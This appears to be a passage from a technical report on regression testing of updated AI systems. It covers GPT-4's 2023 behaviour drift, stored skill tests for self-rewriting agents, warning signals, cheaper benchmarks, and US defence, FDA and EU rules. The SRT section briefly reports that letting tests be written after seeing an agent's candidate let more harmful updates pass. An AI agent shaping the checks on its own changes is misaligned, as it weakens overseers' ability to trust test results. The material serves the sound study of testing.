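The new model's confidence best predicted regressions on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the model's probabilities had moved, including KL divergence, more often improved the prediction. No measure was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely helped. The evidence from programming is weak because one of the two benchmarks had only 10 to 17 regressions per update. The variation between tasks may still help explain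 why earlier studies disagreed about whether divergence predicts forgetting.

### Changed habits and lost abilities in ChatGPT

A 2023 dispute about ChatGPT centred on whether it had lost abilities or was using them differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

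Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

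The 84.0% comes from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%, so the result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues chose composites at random, and about 95% of the composites in their range have a factor below 30. The March model could probably recognise many of these easy cases and answered "prime" for the rest.

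GPT-4's way of answering certainly changed. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from writing out the steps. The June version may still have been able to write out the steps but stopped doing so. A prompt that made it write them out again would have tested this.

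The programming results are a clearer example of a changed habit. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% for March. The test had only 50 problems, so the improvement could be partly chance, but the results don't suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

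Answers also changed on tasks where average accuracy changed little. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't rerun the exam on the same version to see how many answers would change anyway. They did so for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey, where 27% of answers changed between versions and 2.8% to 7.0% changed between repeated runs of the same version.

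When other software depends on a model's output, how the model presents its answers can matter more than its abilities. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an agent that searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one case from March, the model found the right answer, but the agent's software couldn't read the answer because its format was wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in a model's behavior can break a product as badly as a loss of capability. Both are regressions for the product's users, but developers may be able to correct a change in behavior with a new prompt or a few lines of code, whereas a lost capability may force them to go back to the old model. In 2023, developers had to work quickly because OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

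## Trials of cheaper regression tests

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their regressions by promising more tests, which will make each update slower and more expensive. Several research groups have been looking for ways to find regressions with less testing. Developers choosing among these methods need to know how much each one costs, which regressions it misses, and whether it works for a new module that has no past runs to learn from.

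### Tests written from past runs

Some agents rewrite their own skills as they gain experience, and a rewrite that helps with the current task can harm older ones. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, propose giving each skill its own small set of stored tests. Their method, SRT, works as follows:

1. Save up to 64 past runs in which the agent used the skill, including failures, with a record of every tool call.
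2. Have a language model write eight tests from these runs. Each test has a reworded task as its input and a label, "critical" or "warning".
3. When the agent proposes a new version of the skill, run that version on the eight inputs.
4. If it passes every test, commit it, so that it replaces the old version. If it fails more than four critical tests, reject it.
5. In all other cases, show the agent what failed and let it repair the skill, up to three times. Rerun the same eight tests after each repair, and reject the new version if it still fails any of them.
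6. Every 50 rounds of learning, write a fresh set of tests from the latest runs.

There are three kinds of tests. An outcome test compares the final answer with one that was correct in the past. If no program can make the comparison, five language-model judges vote instead. A trace test checks how the agent worked, for example whether it called one tool before another. A negative test checks that the agent doesn't repeat a mistake from a failed run.

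Yi and colleagues use an invented example to show why outcome tests aren't enough. A skill removes duplicate passages from search results and then ranks the rest. An update adds a better ranking method but accidentally drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay correct on many inputs, so the outcome tests pass, but a trace test fails because the step is missing. The agent then restores the step and keeps the better ranking method.

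SRT was tested with four methods of rewriting skills on three benchmarks. In all 12 combinations, accuracy on old tasks ended 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher with SRT than without it, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. At the default settings, SRT added about 14% to the running time. That figure compares SRT with learning that has no regression tests, so it doesn't show how much time SRT saves over a full retest.

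SRT reduced the loss of accuracy on old tasks but did not eliminate it. In the combination with the largest losses, accuracy fell by 18.7 points without SRT and by 7.3 points with it.

Storing the tests mainly saves money. In the same combination, Yi and colleagues had the language model write new tests for every update instead. At the same cost as SRT, it could write four tests per update, and the loss was 8.9 points. With eight per update, the loss was 7.1 points, slightly smaller than with SRT, but the overhead rose to 23.1%.

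Fixed tests also prevent the agent's changes from influencing how SRT judges them. Among the versions that SRT accepted after a repair, 9% harmed old tasks, compared with 24% when the language model instead wrote new tests after seeing each candidate.

The stored tests helped people too. Eighteen graduate students judged whether updates were harmful. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changes to the skill, and 84.6% when they also saw SRT's tests. Their median time per update fell from 95 to 61 seconds.

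### A bound on the loss

Yi and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an accepted update can harm old tasks. Suppose n old tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, depend on a skill. A task is covered if passing the tests guarantees that its score has not fallen. Coverage is the share of the tasks that are covered.

By this definition, a covered task loses nothing. An uncovered task can lose at most 1, by going from complete success to complete failure. If u tasks are uncovered, the total loss is at most u, and the average loss is at most

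u / n = 1 − coverage.

With 100 old tasks and 80% coverage, the 20 uncovered tasks could all start failing after the update, so average accuracy could fall by up to 20 points. If 8 of those 20 were already failing, accuracy could fall by at most 12 points.

Yi and colleagues call the bound an accounting rule. It assumes that tests catch every decline on the tasks they cover, which real tests don't do. They estimate that a covered task gets worse despite passing its tests 2.5% of the time when a program checks the answer and 7% of the time when language models judge it. Allowing for these errors raises the limit on the expected loss at 80% coverage from 20 points to 22 points with program checks and 25.6 points with language model judges.

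In their experiments, they also had to use a looser measure of coverage, counting a task as covered if it belonged to the same group of behaviours as a test input. By this measure, 86% of old tasks were covered, but those tasks accounted for 58% of the total loss. A covered task got worse after 4.0% of accepted updates, compared with 18% for an uncovered one. The tests therefore made a loss much less likely but didn't rule it out, so developers can't get a guarantee by putting the 86% into the formula.

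The bound also applies to only one update. Each refresh replaces the tests, so a task covered during one update can lose coverage in a later one. Of the groups of behaviours that SRT protected at the start, 78% still had coverage at the end. Over many updates, the total loss could exceed the bound for a single update.

### What SRT misses

In an audit of 600 artificial edits, half of them harmful, SRT missed 11% of the harmful edits and rejected 8% of the harmless ones. The harmful edits included making a skill too specific, swapping a tool for one that behaves differently, and dropping a necessary step. SRT did worse on other kinds of faults, missing 34% of those in which one call left something behind that affected a later call, and 47% of those involving irreversible actions, such as sending a message before checking it.

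SRT's results on real changes are less favourable than those from the audit. Yi and colleagues applied SRT retrospectively to 204 changes that people had made to a public collection of skills. Developers later had to repair an old behaviour after 23 of these changes. SRT would have rejected 7 of the 23, asked for repairs to another 4 and accepted the remaining 12. Yi and colleagues emphasise that later repairs were 6.2 times as common among the changes SRT rejected as among those it accepted. A rejection is therefore a useful warning for a reviewer, but a developer who relied on SRT alone would have let about half of the known regressions through. The sample is small, and some harmful changes may never have led to a repair.

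A new skill has no history, so SRT accepts it without a test. New skills made up 18% of all proposals and about a quarter of the changes that SRT accepted at the first attempt. A new skill gets its own tests at the next refresh, up to 50 rounds later. Those tests check only that skill, but Tank and Nama's customs-duty example suggests that a new skill may also affect tasks that never call it.

GRASP, the method of Moll and colleagues, limits regression testing by trying each new skill on at most 18 tasks that the agent had passed. An alternative is to rerun all the existing skills' tests whenever a new skill arrives. Agents on the largest benchmark began with an average of 62 skills, so this would take almost 500 runs per new skill, assuming eight tests for each existing skill.

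Passing all of SRT's separate tests also doesn't show that the whole library works. For example, if two skills store data under the same name, changing both at once can corrupt the data even though each skill passes its own tests. Yi and colleagues ran 180 trials in which they changed two skills that shared a helper program. With separate tests, at least one of the skills stopped working properly in 28.8% of trials. An additional test of the shared helper reduced this to 18.4%.

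The additional test reportedly caught 71% of the interactions that the separate tests had missed. A similar test caught only 52% with groups of five skills that shared various resources. Developers also have to know what the skills share before they can write such a test.

### Warning signals

Some methods try to predict regressions without using the correct answers. On six benchmarks, Sheng and Lu tested several signals for doing this, including the new model's confidence in its own answer, the divergence between the old and new models' probabilities, and representation drift, which is how much the network's internal activity on the same text has changed. They found no signal that was best for every task or update.

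Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it rated a randomly chosen regression as riskier than a randomly chosen question without one. A useless signal would score 50%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's low confidence scored 82% to 85%. But this test included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and developers can't identify those without grading its answers. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the score fell to between 59% and 63%. A likely reason is that low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong.

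Developers who use these signals don't have to grade answers, but they still have to run the new model on every question, and measuring divergence or drift requires the old model as well. They also need access to the models' probabilities or internal activity, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

Sheng and Lu also tried using the signals after an update. They ranked requests by risk and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model. This fixes some regressions but also loses some of the new model's improvements.

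Sheng and Lu report three examples. On mathematics problems, confidence caught 40.0% of the regressions. Divergence caught 26.7%, and using it lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points. On one programming benchmark, a measure related to divergence caught 30.8%, but the fallback lost as many correct answers as it restored. On the other programming benchmark, divergence caught 5 of 17 regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of three problems. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so the benefit on a new update will probably be smaller.

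The same idea could work for an added module, which the system would leave out when a request looks risky. Sheng and Lu tested only new versions of whole models, so their results don't show which signal would identify risky requests.

Warning signals can also help decide which tests to run first. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups coding tasks on which the old agent behaved similarly and had similar success. It runs a few tasks from each group on the new version, looks for signs in the new logs that failure has become more likely, and ranks the groups accordingly. After changes to prompts and models, this method ranked the groups with regressions higher than a random order did. However, a random order is a weak baseline, and the method needs detailed logs from the old version.

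### Smaller benchmarks

Developers can also save money by running a fixed subset of a benchmark. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups coding tasks by how often earlier versions of the agent solved them, then selects the tasks in each group on which the agent's past behaviour was most typical. Running 10% of the tasks cut the cost by about 90%, and the median error in the estimated success rate was below 5 percentage points.

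These trials measure how well the smaller benchmark estimates the overall score but don't count missed regressions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's agent, acknowledges the same limitation in its own results. A sample can give a good estimate of the score even if it contains none of the broken tasks. If an update breaks 5 of 500 tasks, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of them. Selecting typical tasks could make a miss more likely if the update breaks unusual ones.

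The selection needs at least one earlier full run, and it can go out of date. *Efficiently Ranking Software Variants with Minimal Benchmarks* (2025) found that a reduced set of program-repair tests did not correctly capture how newer models behaved. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) needs no past runs because it selects tasks by their descriptions, for example by taking those with the longest descriptions first. But the length of a description doesn't indicate which functions a new module might break.

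### Checking how the agent reached its answer

Tests that check only an agent's final answer can miss a change in how the agent works. Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026), in *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, tested two related business skills. The first divides a company's revenue among nine applications by how much computing each uses. The second also calculates each application's costs and productivity.

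Vo and colleagues wrote 104 checks for the first skill and 80 for the second. Some examine the final numbers, and others examine the steps, such as whether the agent read its data back from the database before dividing the revenue. The checks contain placeholders for the expected values, which a separate program fills in from the current data at test time, so developers can reuse the checks when the figures change. If the checks for the second skill had used fixed values, at least one value would have been wrong in 80 of that skill's 120 runs.

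Of 240 runs, 175 produced the correct final numbers, but 162 of those failed at least one other check, for example by skipping steps or requesting the wrong data. These failures are not a count of regressions, because all 120 runs of the revenue skill failed something, and a check that the old version also failed can't reveal a regression. Some checks failed runs for harmless tool calls, and others for breaking rules that the skill's instructions never stated.

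A comparison of two versions of the instructions is more relevant to regression testing. Every run of the revenue skill produced the correct revenue, so a test of that answer would have found no difference between the versions. But when GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex, it passed 95.0% of the checks with the longer instructions and 82.1% with the shorter ones. In Claude Code, the same model passed 94.5% with the longer instructions and 95.7% with the shorter ones. The shorter instructions left out some requirements, so developers would still have to decide which failures were regressions and which came from obsolete tests.

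A run cost $3.58 on average, with a median of $1.23. These figures exclude the work of writing the checks by hand, which could easily cost more than the runs. Developers can write checks for a new skill from its intended procedure, without needing any past runs. These checks only show whether the new skill follows that procedure, so developers also have to run checks for older skills to find any damage to them. Vo and colleagues did not test the method on a real upgrade of a model or tool.

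### Rechecking skills after a model update

When developers replace a language model, they also need to know whether skills tuned on the old model still help the new one. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills that make a model enlarge parts of a screenshot before clicking. A full recheck runs the new model on each task with and without the skill.

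They also tried a method called replay, which reuses the enlarged images that the old model chose. The new model only has to look at these images and click, which takes one request per task, compared with two to four for the whole skill. Including the runs without the skill, which both methods need, replay took just over half as many requests as the full recheck.

Replay works badly when the old model enlarged the wrong area. In 4% to 18% of tasks, depending on the models and benchmark, none of the enlarged images contained the target. The new model clicked correctly on at most 9% of these tasks in replay, compared with 21% to 45% when it chose which areas to enlarge. Replay can therefore make a useful skill look harmful if the new model is better at choosing where to zoom in.

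Zhang and colleagues used the results to decide which skills to keep, then tested those decisions on other applications. Decisions based on replay did at least as well as those based on the full recheck. But no skill clearly changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the model changed, so the experiment didn't test whether replay can detect such a change. In three of the four comparisons, keeping the old decisions without new tests gave the best possible result.

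The full recheck also made mistakes. In one comparison, it kept two skills because they seemed harmless on 96 tasks, with measured effects of a 1.0-point gain and no change. On other applications, they lowered accuracy by 5.6 and 10.4 points. A larger or more varied set of tasks might have prevented this. Replay could not have tested either skill when it was new, because no images would have been stored.

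### Robust, cheap and quick

In 2020, Porter and colleagues saw no clear way to make testing robust, cheap and quick, and suspected that even two of these would be hard to combine. The table compares the newer methods' trial results.

| Method | Cost | Regressions missed | Use for a new module |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT | About 14% more running time than with no tests | 11% of artificial ones, 12 of 23 real ones | Accepts it untested |
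| Fallback to the old model | Both models must stay available | 60–71% with the better signal in each example | Not tested |
| 10% of a benchmark | About 10% of a full run | Not measured | Needs earlier full runs |
| Process checks | $3.58 per run, plus writing the checks | Not measured | Can check the module's own procedure |
| Replay of stored images | Just over half of a full recheck | Not measured | Needs stored images |

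Testing can now be both cheap and quick. Running fewer tests usually saves time as well as money, since developers can run the remaining tests simultaneously. Sequential testing, as in AgentAssay, is a partial exception because it has to wait for earlier results to save runs. SRT's repairs also have to happen one after another, but three in four proposals needed none.

The robustness of these methods is much less certain, because only some of the trials measured missed regressions, and in those the miss rate depended heavily on the kind of change. The Hybrid Selector missed no large performance drops in its robot trial, but it depends on modules that can attempt the whole task alone.

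Running more tests helps to some extent. When Yi and colleagues raised the number of tests per skill from 8 to 12, SRT missed 9% of the edits that made a skill too specific, down from 14%, but its combined accuracy on old and new tasks did not improve. More tests of the same skills wouldn't reveal an interaction that none of them covers, and the full recheck of visual skills shows that even running every available test can lead to the wrong decision.

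Porter and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about combining low cost with speed, at least for systems with good stored tests. Their complaint still holds for a new module that may disturb functions that its own tests don't cover, because most of the cheaper methods need a history that the module doesn't have. GRASP can test the module's effect on only a few of the tasks the agent already passed.

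## How a risk assessment could set the amount of retesting

Developers who add a module to a large system can rarely test every old function thoroughly, so they have to decide which functions get most of the test runs. Porter and colleagues want to base this decision on a risk assessment that takes fragility into account. They take the general approach from the Pentagon's testing of ordinary software.

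### Test levels for ordinary software

Gilmore (2010), in *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems*, explains the Pentagon's method. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. Testers first list what could go wrong with each capability of a new system or update. They then rate the likelihood of each risk and its impact on the mission. The guidelines let testers choose their own scales, but give this example with three ratings for each:

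| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Moderate impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Level II | Level III | Level III |
| Possible | Level I | Level II | Level III |
| Negligible | Level I | Level I | Level II |

- Level I relies mainly on data from tests that take place anyway, such as the developers' own.
- Level II adds an independent trial in which typical users work with the system.
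- Level III is a full, independent operational test.

A capability gets the highest level assigned to any of its risks. Suppose testers assess an update to a program for ordering supplies. They think a confusing menu is likely but would have minimal impact, which gives Level II. A slow response is possible, also with minimal impact, which gives Level I. Losing orders would be severe but has a negligible likelihood, which gives Level II. The update therefore gets Level II. If the testers later decided that losing orders was possible, the update would get Level III.

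Several details of the guidelines would also suit AI systems. When in doubt, testers should rate the likelihood high. Irreversible changes, such as some conversions of stored data, need at least Level II. Testers also consider how much the system has changed in total since its last full operational test, so they notice when many small updates add up to a large change. The impact rating can be lower if another system can perform the same function.

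The guidelines are still in use for business software. *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, a page from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), refers readers to them for setting the level of testing.

The guidelines are a less natural model for AI systems than Porter and colleagues suggest. The levels determine how independent and realistic the testing is, not how many old tests to repeat. Regression testing appears only in a list of questions, where testers ask whether the developer has done it thoroughly. The guidelines also exclude weapons. Gilmore doubts that a risk-based approach would help much with other kinds of system, because so many of their risks involve possible deaths. As the table shows, if nearly every failure is severe, nearly every capability gets Level II or III, and the assessment saves little testing.

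### Where fragility fits

Fragility affects the likelihood rating. It matters most for functions of moderate impact, where likelihood alone can move the level from I to III. For functions of severe impact, knowing that they are robust can at best lower the level from III to II.

A fragile function can keep working after a change that doesn't affect it, so testers also need to judge how likely the new module is to disturb each function. Porter and colleagues give no formula for combining this likelihood with the function's fragility. Their closest method is for deciding which autonomous systems to test together before a military operation.

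One proposal is to draw the systems as a network and label each connection with how likely the interaction is, how critical it is to the mission, and how brittle it is. A connection through a person is usually less brittle than one between two machines, because people can adapt. A chain of five connections can therefore matter more than a chain of two, if the shorter chain is unlikely to be used and includes a person. Testers would start with experts' estimates and replace them with test results as they get them.

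Testers would then run quick, rough simulations of many combinations, examine the suspicious ones in more detailed simulations, and save live tests for the most important cases. The same approach could work for modules within one system. But Porter and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on an accurate map of the connections. Within one system, a shared prompt or network may connect every module to every other.

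### Measuring fragility

Developers of neural networks already test robustness by disabling parts of a network or corrupting its inputs. Porter and colleagues want testers to extend this to the whole system, by simulating what happens when entire modules fail or receive bad data. For example, testers could run the full set of tests on a simulated drone, then disable its camera module and run the tests again. They would repeat this for each other module and record which functions failed each time.

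Porter and colleagues propose these tests mainly to find out how a system would cope with battle damage, cyber-attacks, corrupted files and ordinary breakdowns. The tests are less informative about new modules. If an agent does all its arithmetic with a calculator tool, removing the tool will always break its arithmetic. This shows that the arithmetic depends on the tool, but not that a slight change would break it. The arithmetic might be very robust to everything except the tool's removal.

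Testers could get a more gradual measure of fragility by adding a little noise to a module's input, increasing it in steps, and noting when each function fails. A function that fails at the first step is more fragile than one that fails at the fifth. But noise is a poor imitation of a new skill description or a retrained controller. Removing groups of weights from a network, which an earlier section suggested, has the same limitation.

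Porter and colleagues also propose a test that is much closer to a real update. Testers replace one of the system's sensors, measure how far performance falls, then retrain the system and record how much time, data and computing power it needs to recover. They call this ability to adapt plasticity. Plasticity can conflict with performance, because a system tuned closely to one sensor may do better with that sensor but worse with any other.

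In another invented example, one system recognises 95% of vehicles and a second recognises 93%. After a change of camera, the first falls to 60% and needs 20,000 new images to recover, while the second falls to 85% and needs 2,000. A buyer who expects to replace the camera every year might well prefer the second system, although the first would score higher on an ordinary test. Porter and colleagues want buyers to have this information when they choose between suppliers, partly because it would encourage suppliers to make systems that are easier to upgrade. They also warn that developers may have less data to train a later capability than they had for the original system.

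Fragility affects how likely a function is to break, and plasticity affects how long it stays broken, so they would enter a risk assessment in different places. Gilmore excludes cost and delay from the impact rating, so slow retraining would count toward that rating only if users had to manage without the function in the meantime. Often they wouldn't have to, because developers can restore the old version of a program. Restoring the old version may be impossible after a hardware change, so plasticity matters much more in that case.

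### Fielding a system in stages

Some systems are too dangerous to test fully and too complicated to simulate well. Porter and colleagues give the example of a robot that does the whole job of a neurosurgeon. Brains vary from patient to patient, and an error of a millimetre can be serious, so no simulator is likely to replace live tests completely. They propose treating such a system like a junior doctor:

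1. Train all of its skills, but approve only the useful skill with the lowest risk.
2. While the system uses that skill in the field, have it record what it would have done with its riskier skills. It doesn't act on these "shadow" decisions.
3. If the shadow decisions are good enough, approve the next skill under close supervision.
4. Reduce the supervision as the system proves competent, and repeat the process with a riskier skill.

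An uncrewed fighter aircraft might start by flying reconnaissance and recording when it would have carried out an electronic attack. If testers were satisfied with these decisions, they could allow it to carry out these attacks, with a person approving each one. The system has to record its own decisions and the conditions in which it made them, because human observers could not keep up.

This is a good way to find out whether a new skill makes sensible decisions, but a much weaker way to find out whether it breaks old skills. A shadow decision never moves the aircraft, uses its fuel or changes what its camera sees, so it can't disturb reconnaissance in these ways. Like a replayed recording of a tool's responses, the record also stops being useful once the new skill would have acted differently. Porter and colleagues accept that approved skills may need regression testing when developers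 change something that affects them. Testers should rerun the reconnaissance tests in Step 3, which is the first chance to do so with the new skill in action.

Porter and colleagues also recommend software that takes control when a system enters forbidden conditions. The US Air Force was developing a version that could take over from an aircraft's less-tested software. Such a safeguard makes a failure less severe without making it less likely. Under the Pentagon's table, reducing the impact from severe to moderate would lower the level of testing for every risk except a likely one. But the safeguard would then be a function that must never fail, so testers would have to check that it still works after each new module is added.

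### Dividing a fixed number of test runs

Three levels of testing are too coarse to divide a budget among many functions. An invented example shows how testers could use fragility to divide it more precisely.

Suppose testers try 20 small changes on a copy of a system with two equally important functions, A and B. One of the changes breaks function A, and six break function B. The developers then install a new module, and the testers have 300 runs to check both functions.

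They can estimate each function's chance of breaking by adding 1 to the number of failures and 2 to the number of changes. This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it prevents a function that has never failed from getting an estimate of zero:

- A: (1 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 2/22, or about 9%
- B: (6 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 7/22, or about 32%

If the testers divide the 300 runs in the same proportion, A gets 2/9 of them, or about 67, and B gets 7/9, or about 233.

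If a failure of A would do more damage, they can multiply A's estimate by its relative severity before dividing the runs:

| Severity of A compared with B | Runs for A | Runs for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 | 233 |
| 2 times | 109 | 191 |
| 5 times | 176 | 124 |
| 10 times | 222 | 78 |

Severity can easily outweigh the measured difference in fragility. Severity is also usually a matter of judgement, so measuring fragility carefully doesn't make the final split of retesting precise.

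The benefit over an even split is fairly small. Suppose both functions used to pass every time and a regression makes the affected function fail on 1% of runs. With 67 runs for A and 233 for B, testers will miss a regression in A 51% of the time and one in B 10% of the time. If the estimated 9% and 32% chances of an update breaking A and B are right, they will miss about 7.7 regressions per 100 updates, compared with about 9.1 if they use 150 runs for each function. An even split would need about 332 runs to match the weighted one, so accounting for fragility saves about 32 runs per update. If a regression causes failures on 10% of runs, testers will almost certainly catch it with either split.

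This calculation suits functions that nearly always work. If a function already fails often, 300 runs are far too few to detect a 2-point loss, which can take about 2,000 pairs by the earlier formula.

Testers should set aside runs for functions that must never fail before dividing the rest among the other functions. To show that a robot's emergency stop fails at most 1% of the time, for example, they need about 300 runs without a failure, however reliable the stop has been in the past.

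### Is fragility worth measuring?

Measuring fragility can take more test runs than it saves. If it takes 30 runs to tell whether a function has broken, testing two functions against 20 changes takes 1,200 runs. If the results save 32 runs per update, the testers would need almost 40 updates to make up for them.

Even after 1,200 runs, the difference between the two functions could be due to chance. If the testers tried the same 20 changes on both, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 6% if the change that broke A also broke B, and 13% if it didn't.

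The trial changes may also differ from the real one. In the retriever experiments, small changes to BM25's settings broke far fewer questions than replacing it did, so testers who relied on the small changes would have greatly underestimated the damage. They might still have learned which questions were most at risk, but the evidence is mixed. The questions BM25 had only narrowly succeeded on were clearly more likely to break in one collection but not in another.

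Developers can avoid most of this work by using real updates instead of artificial ones. The regression tests they already run after each update show which functions broke, so they can keep a running count for each function. Suppose the new module in the example breaks B but not A. The estimates become 2/23 for A and 8/23 for B, and the next 300 runs are split into 60 for A and 240 for B. If the module had broken A but not B, the split would have been 90 for A and 210 for B. Real updates are also more likely than artificial noise to resemble the next update.

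Using past results in this way can reinforce a mistake. A function with a low estimate gets few tests, so testers are more likely to miss its regressions, and the missed regressions keep its estimate low. In the example, they would miss half of the subtle regressions in A and count A as having survived. An occasional full retest with enough runs for every function would correct this. It would also help because old measurements gradually stop applying as the system changes. The Pentagon's question about total change since the last full test could help developers decide when to do the next one.

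Laplace's rule already gives more runs to functions with little evidence. A function C with no history has an estimate of (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%. Adding it to the original example, with equal severity, splits the 300 runs into 30 for A, 105 for B and 165 for C. As testers learn more about C, its share will fall unless it turns out to be fragile. The rule has much the same effect as Gilmore's instruction to rate a risk high when in doubt.

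When a module is of a new kind, evidence is lacking for every function, because each function's history comes from other kinds of change. The safest default is then a full retest, but this can be expensive and covers only the tests that exist. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems.

If nobody has thought of an interaction, nobody will estimate its risk, and it will get no test runs. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so no way of dividing runs among its existing tests would have provided one.

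Engineers can estimate the risk of a power failure from the known failure rates of generators, transformers and cables, and from how these are connected. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that this method doesn't work well for modern AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because new training can change how it fails. The paper recommends rating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each rating, and adding a generous margin to the estimate for risks that nobody has foreseen.

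Their framework addresses harm to society, but both ideas could help with regression testing. Broad bands would discourage testers from reading too much into a difference between 1 and 6 failures. As a margin, testers could reserve some runs for unfamiliar tasks. If they reserved 60 of the 300 runs, A would get 53 and B would get 187. They would have to guess how many to reserve, since nobody can measure the risk of an unforeseen interaction, but the reserved runs would give them some chance of finding one.

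### US defence rules

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of military AI. It adopts much of what Porter and colleagues proposed in general terms. Testers use a risk assessment to help decide how much to test, and they continue testing after the system enters service. They must examine how an AI model interacts with the rest of the system and how several models work together.

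The manual leaves each programme to decide what will trigger new tests after fielding. Programme managers must write down the criteria, and a monitoring plan must identify changes to the system's design or surroundings that may call for more testing. The manual mentions new sensors and data sources as reasons to measure performance again. Test plans must also state what regression testing a retrained model needs.

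The manual leaves fragility out of the factors it tells testers to use when deciding how much to retest. Testers must assess robustness, for example to unusual or hostile inputs, and a programme could choose to use those results in the decision. They must also describe emergent behaviour, but the manual defines this as unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions. Porter and colleagues had warned against that definition. It directs attention to new, unexpected behaviour, whereas a regression often breaks an interaction that developers expected and wanted.

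The manual's scope is a bigger limitation. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. So it currently doesn't cover the language-model agents in this field's experiments, or robot controllers that learn by trial and error.

Guidebooks give more detailed advice. One from the Department of Defense (2025) on autonomous systems recommends testing continuously, recording a system's internal decisions, and certifying it task by task, all of which resemble Porter and colleagues' proposals.

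Autonomous weapons also come under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain.

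A Senate panel has approved a bill that would write testing criteria for such weapons into law. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the record included which update preceded each failure, testers could use it to estimate fragility from real changes. The same article reports that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut funding for its operational test office by two thirds, which would make this work harder.

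### Regulated software and medical devices

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives more specific triggers. It covers language-model features in products such as software for clinical research. One of its six risk categories is "instability under change", where a system passes its tests but later gets worse because of an update or a change in its surroundings.

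Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of regression tests and running all of them after any of these changes:

- a new model or model provider
- a change to the prompt templates or to how the system ranks retrieved passages
- a major update to the documents that the system searches

The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private data, and don't require identical wording. The list doesn't include added tools, though it arguably includes agent skills, because a skill's description changes the prompt.

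Zhou gives priority to tests of functions whose failure would do the most harm, which accounts for severity but not fragility. However, the fixed set also includes failures that testers have seen before, so functions that have already broken get extra attention. This takes some account of fragility with almost no extra work. The framework is based on published research and experience with one product, and Zhou doesn't measure how many regressions it would miss.

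For high-risk uses, Zhou also recommends shadow deployments, in which the system runs alongside the existing process and at first nobody acts on its output. Shadow deployments have the same weakness as shadow decisions in an aircraft.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. In guidance from December 2024, it explained how this works for devices that use AI. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests that each must pass, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

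Every planned change therefore triggers the tests that the plan sets for it. Under the guidance, makers should also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This helps them find interactions, but it differs from rating how easily each existing function breaks. A maker could add such ratings to the plan and promise more tests for the fragile functions.

### European rules and company policies

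The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show through an assessment that their systems comply with it. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that they did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

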